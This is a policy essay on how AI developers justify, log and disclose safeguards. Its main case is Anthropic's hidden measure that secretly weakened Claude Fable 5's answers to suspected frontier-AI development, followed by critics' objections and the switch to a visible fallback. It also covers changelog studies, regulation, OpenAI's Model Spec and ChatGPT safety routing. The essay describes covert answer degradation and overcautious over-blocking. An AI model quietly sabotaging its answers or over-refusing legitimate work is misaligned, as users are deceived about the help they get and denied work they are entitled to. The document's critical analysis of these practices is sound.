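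Anthropic listed three ways of weakening the answers. It could alter the prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of its parameters. The company estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

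On a service with a million requests a day, 0.03% is 300 requests. That includes every request the safeguard acts on, rightly or wrongly, so there are at most 300 false alarms a day, but we can't tell from it how many of the 300 came from people who were really building a frontier model. Even a small share of traffic can be mostly false alarms, as with the detector in the earlier example, which flagged only 0.1% of traffic and was wrong in over 99% of its flags.

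The original section gave two reasons for the restriction. The first was danger to the public. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It cited its February 2026 Risk Report for the argument, said it was unsure how severe the risks were, and noted that recent models could accelerate their own development. The second reason was contractual. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban mostly restrains people who intend to obey it. A technical safeguard would also slow down "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

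This safeguard is easy to confuse with the one against distillation, which also hinders competitors, but Anthropic announced that one in the launch post and made it visible from the start. This safeguard is also separate from the US government's later restriction of Fable, though both appear in the title of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

### What the critics objected to

People reacted within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected many of the responses for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work, and concluded that Anthropic was anti-science and therefore anti-safety.

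He was more careful in his own post. He accepted the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built one more classifier for AI research. He read the measure as a way to entrench the company's lead, because Anthropic had chosen a different, hidden method for the one area where its rivals work. That suspicion was reasonable given the evidence he had. The original section contained no technical explanation for the difference, though Anthropic gave one later.

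Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes him calling the announcement "shockingly hostile". He wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use talk of AI safety as hype "to justify monopolistic behavior". If he is right, a doubtful rationale does harm well beyond the requests it blocks, because people may stop believing the developer's better rationales.

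Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that the rule applied to everyone except the company that wrote it. Anthropic, which he considered the leading lab, would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening the model for others who tried to do the same. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and the gap in power would grow.

Other critics doubted that anyone could tell exactly which work was restricted. The software developer Jonathon Ready pointed out that Anthropic had given examples but no clear line, and that ordinary companies now train their own models. His small app uses a ranking model he trained himself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in AI safety research could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable at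 all. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, asked what would happen to people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The stated target was much narrower than that, but users can't confirm that their work is unaffected if they can't see the safeguard.

The programmer Simon Willison doubted the harm itself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), he wrote that talk of self-improving AI still felt "pretty science-fiction" to him. He also disliked the idea of a model that corrupted its answers to slow down research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

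### A defence of the restriction, though not of the secrecy

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable. Those reasons might concern competition or safety, and he thought the restriction was reasonable either way. He also questioned comparing Fable with the same model without the extra safeguards, because Anthropic was never going to release that version. The realistic alternative was Opus 4.8 for every request, and a user who hits the visible safeguard still gets Opus 4.8.

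Mowshowitz agreed with the critics about the secrecy. He accepted that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, because a visible one shows an attacker which phrasings get through, but he thought Anthropic should have counted the worry that secrecy causes. If the hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of requests and led people to worry about 3% of them, the worry would do more damage than a visible safeguard that downgraded 0.3%. He chose these figures for illustration, and nobody measured how many users were actually worried. Still, Anthropic's estimate left this cost out, and any justification for a hidden safeguard has to include the people who wonder whether it has affected them as well as the people it affects.

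### The switch to a visible fallback

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. Developers whose software calls Claude through the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

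Anthropic's developer account on X gave the explanation that had been missing, most of which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and launch it quickly with very few false positives. The fuller text that Mowshowitz quotes adds that the visible version would produce more false positives until the classifiers improved.

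The new version of the safeguard was more honest but less precise. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* commented that Fable had already downgraded them for checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Because the reader knew about the downgrade, they could report the mistake through the feedback buttons or the appeal form, and Anthropic could use the report to improve the classifier. The essay had warned that a hidden safeguard would prevent this kind of correction, and that its scope could then grow without outsiders noticing.

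The essay also raises a question that Anthropic's explanation doesn't answer. If hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, why didn't the company use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attack would be worse? There may be a good technical answer, but a reviewer should have had it before the launch. The proposer needs to justify the chosen action as well as the restriction. Neither of the two original reasons gave grounds for secrecy.

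### Comparing the two versions of the rationale

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and added a changelog. There it stated that an earlier version had described the initial safeguard, and that it had updated section 1.5 to reflect the fallback. Applying the six questions to both versions of section 1.5 shows how much of the rationale changed.

| Question | Version of 9 June | Version of 11 June |
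|---|---|---|
| Harm and who suffers it | Faster AI development, especially by developers with weaker safeguards; no victims named | The same |
| Causal path | Claude speeds up other developers; recent models can accelerate their own development | Claude speeds up other developers |
| Evidence | A reference to the February 2026 Risk Report; severity uncertain | The same |
| Why current rules miss it | The terms of service don't stop people who are willing to break them | The same |
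| Cost to legitimate use | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | Should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research; no figures |
| Finding that would show a mistake | None | None |

Anthropic's reasons for the restriction barely changed, which fits its position that only the secrecy had been wrong. But it dropped its estimate of the restriction's negative effects just when it expected them to grow. The changelog mentions the new description but not the missing figures. If nobody had measured the new version yet, Anthropic could have said so and promised a figure later.

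The section also no longer includes the remark about models accelerating their own development. That remark was the only part that explained why Anthropic was acting in June 2026, even though the terms of service had already banned competing models for some time. Without it, readers have to work out from the rest of the card what had changed.

#### How strong the evidence was

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model could not automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It found that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reached a consistent conclusion.

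Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic judged the model too weak to cross its own threshold for accelerating AI research, yet strong enough that rivals shouldn't use it for their own AI research. Both judgments can be right because the threshold is very high. A tool that made a rival's engineers 20% faster would fall far short of it but might still matter. The rationale would then need an estimate of this smaller effect, and section 1.5 doesn't include one.

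The relevant effect is also limited to Fable's advantage over Opus 4.8, which blocked users can still use. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of software tasks that the company Cognition drew from real open-source projects, Anthropic reports that Fable scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. This substantial difference gives the first reason some support. But FrontierCode measures general programming, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a well-funded lab would train a frontier model with Fable than with Opus 4.8.

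#### "Competitive use" and national security

The title of section 7.6 in the revised card is more relevant here than its content, because it refers to "our competitive use safeguards", whereas section 1.5 refers to frontier LLM development. The section discusses how the original safeguard affected the model. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress, but the launched version caused no measured increase.

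The title shows that Anthropic used two names for the safeguard, one for each of its two reasons. A reviewer who read only section 7.6 would reasonably take competition to be the main reason. But the title could just describe the conduct that the terms of service forbid, so it doesn't prove that the company's real aim was commercial.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then gave a further reason, national security, alongside its terms of service. A spokesperson said that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguard kept adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising their own chips. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also clarified that foreign adversaries were the primary target.

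This rationale may well have been part of the thinking from the start, since Understanding AI inferred a worry about Chinese rivals from the original text. But it protects the technological lead of one group of countries, whereas section 1.5 concerned the public's exposure to poorly safeguarded AI. It also gives little reason to restrict an American university. When a developer adds a reason after criticism, the reviewer shouldn't assume it is an excuse, but should apply the same six questions to it and ask the developer to add it to the official text.

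### When a safeguard also makes money

Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before it released Fable, and it benefits financially from a safeguard that hinders competitors. That does not by itself discredit the safety reason, because whether faster AI development endangers people does not depend on Anthropic's income. Similarly, a bank that stops a fraudulent transfer saves itself a refund, but it also protects its customer from a real fraud.

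A reviewer can rely less on the developer's own judgement when the developer benefits from the safeguard. When Anthropic released Fable with classifiers that sent a broad range of biology questions to a weaker model, it risked annoying paying customers, so the decision was some evidence that people in the company took the danger seriously. A decision to block competitors is much weaker evidence, because a company might make it with no safety concern. The reviewer then has to examine the harm and its causal path directly. Three tests help to show how much the decision depends on the safety reason.

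#### Would the rule exist without the benefit?

We can't observe what a company would have decided without a commercial interest, but a rule's scope often shows which reason produced it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid customers to build competing products and list training any AI or machine-learning model as an example. A safeguard designed only to enforce that clause would cover much more than frontier development. Anthropic chose a much narrower target, which fits the safety rationale better.

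Other features count against the stated rationale. Anthropic says that it worries about developers who lack adequate safeguards, so one would expect it to make exceptions for developers who have them. It announced a similar exception for biology, a trusted access programme for vetted users with beneficial projects. Section 1.5 mentions no such route for careful AI developers, and offering one would reduce Anthropic's advantage.

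The timing fits both a concern about capability and a wish to keep the model from competitors. Anthropic had competitors long before June 2026 but introduced this safeguard only with its most capable model, as one would expect if capability was the concern. But Anthropic also has more to gain from keeping a more capable model from competitors.

#### Does the rule bind the developer too?

This is Howard's objection. If the harm is a faster overall pace of AI development, the rule fails this test, because it doesn't matter who causes the acceleration, and the developer at the frontier probably contributes more than most. Anthropic wrote in the card that its own staff had used the model extensively before release. The Center for AI Safety also reports that Anthropic thought having the option of a slowdown would be good for the world, but indicated that it would not pause alone because the "least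 cautious" developers could then catch up.

An exemption for a developer with strong safeguards is easier to justify by the narrower harm that Anthropic emphasised, which is the acceleration of developers with weaker safeguards. A laboratory that tests for biological weapons similarly needs access that the public doesn't have. But the exemption has to apply to anyone who meets the standard, and if only Anthropic qualifies, someone outside the company should confirm that its safeguards are better.

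Howard proposed the reverse arrangement, in which the lab with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research but would let everybody else do so. "By definition," he wrote, "this means the frontier doesn't advance." That doesn't follow, because the other labs could use the leader's model to catch up and then build something better, and the new leader would then have to make the same promise. His arrangement would spread power more evenly, which was half of his complaint, but it might not slow progress at the frontier.

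#### Would a narrower rule do?

If a narrower rule would prevent nearly as much harm, the wider one needs another explanation. Ready's ranking model shows where the Fable rule could be narrower. A developer could restrict requests that show signs of very large training runs and exempt small models, or it could let verified universities and small companies opt out. If national security is the main concern, a rule about chip design and customers linked to particular countries might address most of that concern.

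A test of narrowness has to consider what a safeguard does to each person it affects, as well as how many people it affects. By Anthropic's account, the hidden version affected fewer people than the visible one, so a reviewer who counted only affected requests would have preferred it. But each of those people received a deliberately weakened answer that they had reason to think was the model's best, and they might have relied on it. The visible version affects more people but gives each of them a notice and a decent substitute.

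A legitimate rationale doesn't have to pass all three tests perfectly, and a commercial reason can be respectable in its own right. Companies may refuse to help their competitors, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could have defended the restriction partly on that basis. But a developer shouldn't invoke an urgent public danger to justify a rule that mainly protects its market. The simplest precaution is to state both reasons, then check whether the public danger alone would justify the same rule.

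Without the contract and the competition, section 1.5 contains a plausible harm, a reasonable causal path, thin evidence and no current estimate of the downside. That is enough to support a mild, visible and temporary response while Anthropic gathers better evidence, but it never justified secretly weakening answers.

Anthropic could still answer the sixth question by having experienced teams build a realistic piece of training infrastructure, some with Fable and some with Opus 4.8, and publishing the difference in speed. If the teams with Fable were hardly faster, the restriction would be preventing very little. The same would be true if a competitor released an unrestricted model that was just as good at this work, because anyone affected by the restriction could use that model instead.

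## Recording changes in a log that outsiders can check

Readers need the original wording to compare Anthropic's two rationales for the Fable 5 safeguard, and an outside essay happens to preserve it. They shouldn't have to depend on that essay. A developer's change log should let them reconstruct the old rule and see each material change, whether it tightened or loosened the rule, and the reason for it. Reviewers need the old rule as a baseline and the reasons so that they can test them.

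### Justifications, enumerations and redlines

A justification explains why a policy changed. An enumeration lists the changes. A redline is a marked-up copy of the policy that shows every edit, including trivial ones.

For example, Anthropic's 2025 weapons clause dropped the words "market" and "distribute", and the announcement didn't mention this. A justification might have been that the company had updated its weapons rules to reflect current risks. From an enumeration, readers would have learned that the clause no longer covered marketing or distributing weapons and was therefore looser. In a redline, they would have seen the two words crossed out. A gun shop owner could have acted on the enumeration or the redline, but not on the justification.

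Redlines are hard to manipulate because software can produce them. But they mark a corrected comma and a deleted prohibition the same way, so the reader has to work out which edits matter and whether they expand or narrow the safeguard. After a complete rewrite, nearly every line is marked. A list of changes is much easier to use, but someone at the company chose the items and may have left some out. If the developer publishes both, a reader can check the list against the redline. The developer still has to explain what harm justifies the changes, because a reviewer can't infer that from the edits.

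### A model entry

Suppose a developer goes ahead with the plan to have its biological-weapons classifier read a user's last thirty conversations together. A complete log entry might look like this (all the details are fictional):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and date | BIO-14, in effect from 1 April |
| Layer | Classifier; no change to the usage policy |
| Old rule | "The classifier assesses each conversation separately." |
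| New rule | "The classifier assesses a user's last thirty conversations together." |
| Material difference | Scope: requests that looked harmless one at a time can now trigger a fallback in combination |
| Direction | Tighter; everything the old rule blocked remains blocked |
| Class of change | New route to the same harm; same mandate |
| Reason | Testers obtained a dangerous procedure by splitting it across conversations; link to the full rationale |
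| Expected cost | Biology fallbacks rise from 0.20% to 0.25% of requests, mostly for students |
| Approval | Names or roles of the people who approved the change |
| Previous version | Link to the archived rules and the number of the old classifier |
| Review | 1 July; withdraw the change if staff find only students among the flagged accounts |

The old and new rules are the most important fields because a reader can check several of the others against them. For instance, if the developer had labelled the change a clarification, anyone could see from the two quotations that the label was wrong. The layer also matters because a customer who reads only the usage policy would otherwise not know that anything had changed.

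An entry this specific could help an attacker, who would now know to spread a procedure over more than thirty conversations. The developer could instead write "several recent conversations" in the public entry, state that it has withheld the exact number, and show the full entry to an outside reviewer. Users would still learn that the classifier now reads their conversations together, which many would want to know for privacy reasons.

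### How much existing logs reveal

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers can learn from developers' own accounts of revisions to their frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, developers of the most capable models promise to test for catastrophic dangers and say what they will do if they find them. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, along with every changelog, redline or announcement that accompanied a revision.

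Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these developers and traced 710 commitments across them. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu looked for each earlier commitment in the later version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the later version as additions.

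A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six dimensions:

- **Scope:** what the commitment covers.
- **Threshold or trigger:** when it applies.
- **Actor:** who has to carry it out, including any outside party.
- **Obligation strength:** for example, a move from "will" to "may".
- **Disclosure scope:** what the developer will reveal, and to whom.
- **Consequence:** what has to happen after a given result.

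Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its general subject, but not the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the account didn't identify the change even by subject. The study turns these counts into two rates:

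Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The difference between the two rates is the share of changes that the developer only partly announced.

#### The OpenAI revision

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2, with a log of twelve numbered items, in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes between them: 30 that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 2 that strengthened one, and 10 additions. OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. Counting the partly announced changes as unannounced gives a strict rate of (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57, and leaving them out gives a lenient rate of 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24.

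OpenAI is candid in parts of the log. In the eleventh item, it says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. But none of the twelve items covers the change to the promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 keeps only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. An outside researcher who relied on the log would have believed the promise still stood.

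#### The combined results

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. The other four were all from xAI, which published none. Pooling the eight gives these rates, with relocations and removals counted as weakenings:

| Type of change | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakenings | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthenings | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Additions | 151 | 62% | 27% |
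| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Developers disclosed weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones by the strict measure, but almost as often by the lenient measure. So they mentioned the subject of a commitment about as often whether they had weakened or strengthened it, but they were less likely to make the change clear when they had weakened it. This is a good reason for log entries to have a separate field for whether a change weakens or strengthens a commitment.

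Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words but contained only three discrete items, and it fully announced 28 of 86 material changes. It omitted, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate tended to fall as the number of listed items rose (a rank correlation of −0.58). Zhu takes this as support for listing changes item by item, but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes, and eight pairs are too few to settle the question.

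#### How far to trust the numbers

Language models did all the independent coding. Zhu wrote the coding rules, used a Claude model for the first pass and settled the disputed cases. The later checks also used Claude models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. Two of these models coded a sample of fifty cases. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the developer had announced. Their agreement scores on announcements were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

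The lenient rate depends more on judgement than the strict rate does. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If all the changes in one section of a framework are counted as one, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate 20%. Even the lowest figure would mean that a fifth of the affected sections changed without any identifiable mention. These rates are not evidence that developers meant to hide anything, as Zhu also stresses, because people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences.

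The study covers promises that developers made about their own conduct. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated them, whereas mandate creep usually tightens restrictions on users. The study therefore shows how little readers can learn from developers' logs, but it does not measure the expansion of user-facing safeguards. For those safeguards, the pattern of silence could reverse, with tighter rules more likely to go unannounced, since a company may be keener to advertise a lifted restriction than a new one. Testing this would require tracing usage policies and classifier rules in the same way.

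### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether a changelog that omitted a change would count as misleading.

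According to Zhu, developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. Each update must come with a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Developers must also send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models.

The European duty goes further because it covers how the framework changed as well as why. But a developer could meet it by writing that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, without saying which ones. Zhu wants regulators to require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This seems reasonable, since the people revising a framework already have both versions. Deciding what is material is harder. The Californian Act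 doesn't define "material modification", and a developer that feared penalties might list every edit and bury the important ones. Zhu's six dimensions would at least give regulators a starting point for deciding which changes count.

The early evidence doesn't suggest that requiring a justification makes revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before the Act took effect and 67% for the five published afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the Act had.

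Both sets of rules also don't cover most of the changes that matter for mandate creep, because they apply to frameworks for severe risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if that information is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, according to the State Assembly's bill analysis. The Act wouldn't require a developer to justify extending its classifier to recipes for common recreational drugs, or its usage policy to new kinds of political speech, unless its framework changed as well. According to the National Law Review, developers must separately publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Adding a filter in front of the same model probably wouldn't trigger that duty.

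### OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs in practice

OpenAI's record of changes to the Model Spec, its behaviour specification, includes some version of all three forms. The company publishes the text on GitHub, where anyone can produce a redline by comparing versions line by line. The changelog there is an enumeration, and OpenAI sometimes adds a post explaining its reasons. Old versions, including OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October, stay online at dated addresses. Readers have to look for changes themselves, because OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update.

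The entries vary in quality. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI explains in the September 2025 entry that it renamed its top level of authority from Platform to Root and placed it above the System level, which had been equal to it. A reader can reconstruct the old rule and the direction of the change from that sentence alone. But the August 2026 entry ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits", and a reader has to compare the files to find out what those were.

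The rewrite of 29 October 2026 was a harder test. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI justifies it by explaining that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions as well as specific instructions. The changelog lists the individual changes, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises them. One change makes controlling and communicating side effects, such as the deletion of files during a task, a user-level principle.

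A reader needs to know the old level to tell which way that change moved the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, used a marked-up comparison of the two texts and identified the old level as root. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction but can't override a root-level rule. The change therefore gives users more control and makes the protection against side effects less absolute.

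OpenAI also logged the removal of most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that the removed sections included ones on loving humanity and being curious. These may well be matters of style, but few readers would guess from the log that they had been removed. Still, he considered most of the line edits improvements and thought the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so an incomplete log doesn't by itself show that a revision is unreasonable.

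Anthropic keeps its most detailed record for the Responsible Scaling Policy. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) links to every version since 2023, gives dated summaries of the changes, and promises to log all future changes. It has also published redlines for several revisions, but not for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite and Zhu found to be the policy's largest revision.

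The next revision, version 3.1, shows why a redline is useful even when a developer provides a summary. Anthropic described the revision as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced all 61 commitments and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's summaries did not fully identify two of them. One of those two affected which internal models need a Risk Report, a document in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. A reader of the redline could see that this rule had changed but would have had to work out whether the change strengthened or weakened it.

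Readers have only archived versions and Anthropic's selective announcements for the usage policy. The record is therefore less detailed for the rules Anthropic imposes on others than for the promises it makes about itself. Anyone worried about mandate creep would want the reverse, or preferably equal detail for both.

#### Logs that nobody can verify

To check a changelog, outsiders need the earlier versions of the document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, has an itemised changelog for four versions. But Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts the document, so readers can't confirm the changes Anthropic lists.

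Developers also sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most fixed spelling, links or formatting, but one copy of Meta's version 1.1 contained two material changes, including a narrower definition of which models the framework covers. Two people citing "version 1.1" could therefore mean different rules. Developers can prevent this by giving every new file its own version number and publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the published one.

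### When behaviour changes but the text does not

Even a perfect log of a policy's text would miss many changes to a safeguard. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants, not how the company produces it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it usually writes the text for behaviour up to three months ahead. Models can also learn unintended things in training, or apply a lesson where it doesn't belong.

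Companies sometimes change a model's behaviour before they update its published rules. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, a fast version of its main model, to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. On 27 October, it expanded the Model Spec's self-harm section to cover signs of delusions and mania. Someone who read only the Spec's changelog would have thought the whole effort began at the end of the month, because OpenAI had disclosed the retraining in its release notes instead.

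Retraining can also affect a safeguard by accident. In June 2025, OpenAI released a new version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of its answers, but withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Nobody had proposed changing a safeguard, so a log of safeguard policies would have had no entry for the update. On 10 January 2026, while shortening some of GPT-5.2's thinking times, OpenAI unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting as well, and it didn't restore the setting until 4 February. Although that setting isn't a safeguard, a similar mistake could alter a classifier's threshold, and the developer couldn't log the change until it noticed it.

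Different users may also get different behaviour under the same version of the Spec. On the day of the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 would give shorter and less flattering answers to people on its free and cheapest plans, while the main model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the rewrite and the GPT-6 change in separate entries that don't refer to each other, so a reader can't tell from them whether the change in behaviour was related to the new Spec.

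A developer can close part of this gap by logging model and classifier releases alongside edits to the written rules. Each entry would list the old and new versions, whether the rules had changed, and how often each version blocked requests. For classifiers that staff retrain every few days to stop new attacks, one monthly entry covering all the patches would be more practical than one per patch, as long as it included their total effect on legitimate requests.

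OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that measures how well its models follow the Spec. But when OpenAI finds that a model's behaviour conflicts with the Spec, it says it may correct either one. If it rewrites the Spec to match the model, the compliance score rises even though the model behaves as before. If the unwanted behaviour was excessive caution, the rewrite would turn an accidental expansion of the safeguard into official policy. The log should therefore record whether the developer changed the model or the Spec. To detect changes in behaviour, reviewers need to repeat tests on fixed requests and score the results against the baseline instead of the latest text.

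## Giving notice to users

A change log helps people who look for changes, but most users don't look and first learn about a safeguard when it interferes with what they are doing. These users need direct notice.

### Four kinds of notice

A developer can publish a rule in advance, show a message when the safeguard acts, give a reason specific enough to contest, and offer a way to appeal. A user may get one of these without the others.

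| Kind of notice | What a user can do with it | Mandate creep it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Advance publication | Adjust their work, object, or change services before the rule applies | A new harm, protected interest or action in the written rules |
| A message when the safeguard acts | Rephrase the request, or treat the answer with more caution | A safeguard that acts far more often than its rules suggest |
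| A specific reason | Show that the reason doesn't fit the request | A classifier that now covers conduct outside its mandate |
| A route of appeal | Get the decision reversed | A pattern of errors that nobody would notice in a single case |

Suppose a farmer loses a cow to anthrax and asks a chatbot how long the spores survive in soil. A classifier against biological weapons passes his question to a weaker model. If he had read about the rule a month earlier, he could have found another source of advice. If the developer tells him that a weaker model answered, he can at least ring a vet before he moves the herd. If the developer also tells him the reason, that he seems to want help growing a dangerous agent, he can reply that he wants to get rid of one. If he appeals, a person reads the exchange and corrects the mistake. If fifty farmers appeal in the same month, the developer learns that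 its weapons classifier has started to cover livestock disease.

A reason such as "sensitive content" would not help a user. It applies equally to anthrax, divorce and party politics, so the user couldn't show that it was wrong, and it would stay accurate however far the safeguard spread.

Appeals can also burden the user. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens promises safer AI* reports that OpenAI applies its under-18 safeguards whenever its age-prediction system is unsure of a user's age. Some adults will therefore have to prove their age. OpenAI acknowledges in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it may ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, and that this compromises adults' privacy. Some people with a good case will accept the restriction rather than appeal.

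### Why a system card is a poor way to tell users

Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the model's system card. But a disclosure counts as notice only if the people affected are likely to see it, recognise that it concerns them, and still have time to act. A long technical document usually fails the first two conditions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router, software that picks which model answers a message, and lists "conversation type" among the factors that affect its choice. Users could not have worked out from that phrase that a message about grief might go to a different model. Developers also revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI added information about API safeguards to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 24 April and recorded the addition inside the card, where only someone who reopened it would see it.

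Technical disclosure still has value because specialists read it and tell everyone else, as they did with Fable 5. But that was the launch of a famous model, and specialists might not spread the word about a small change to an older model. A reviewer should treat the card as evidence about the safeguard and ask separately how users were supposed to hear of it.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI added ChatGPT's router in August 2025, along with GPT-5. Many subscribers preferred GPT-4o, an older and warmer model, and OpenAI soon restored it for them. In an update that Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

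On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would "soon" also send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A reasoning model works through a problem before replying. OpenAI said it was previewing its plans so that people wouldn't have to wait for launches to learn about them, but it gave no start date and didn't say whether users would see the switch.

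Users noticed the router on 27 September. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and would name the active model if asked. OpenAI updated its *ChatGPT Release Notes* on 25 and 29 September but didn't mention safety routing there until 3 October. By then it was changing the system again, to send messages on sensitive topics to the newly retrained GPT-5 Instant.

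#### The complaints

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users couldn't turn the routing off and often couldn't tell when it happened. In the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user still suspected a bug after customer support said it was a safety test. Other subscribers were sure that OpenAI was trying to save money. They couldn't easily rule this out, because ChatGPT also changes models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when someone reaches a usage limit. But many experts and users welcomed the safety features, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

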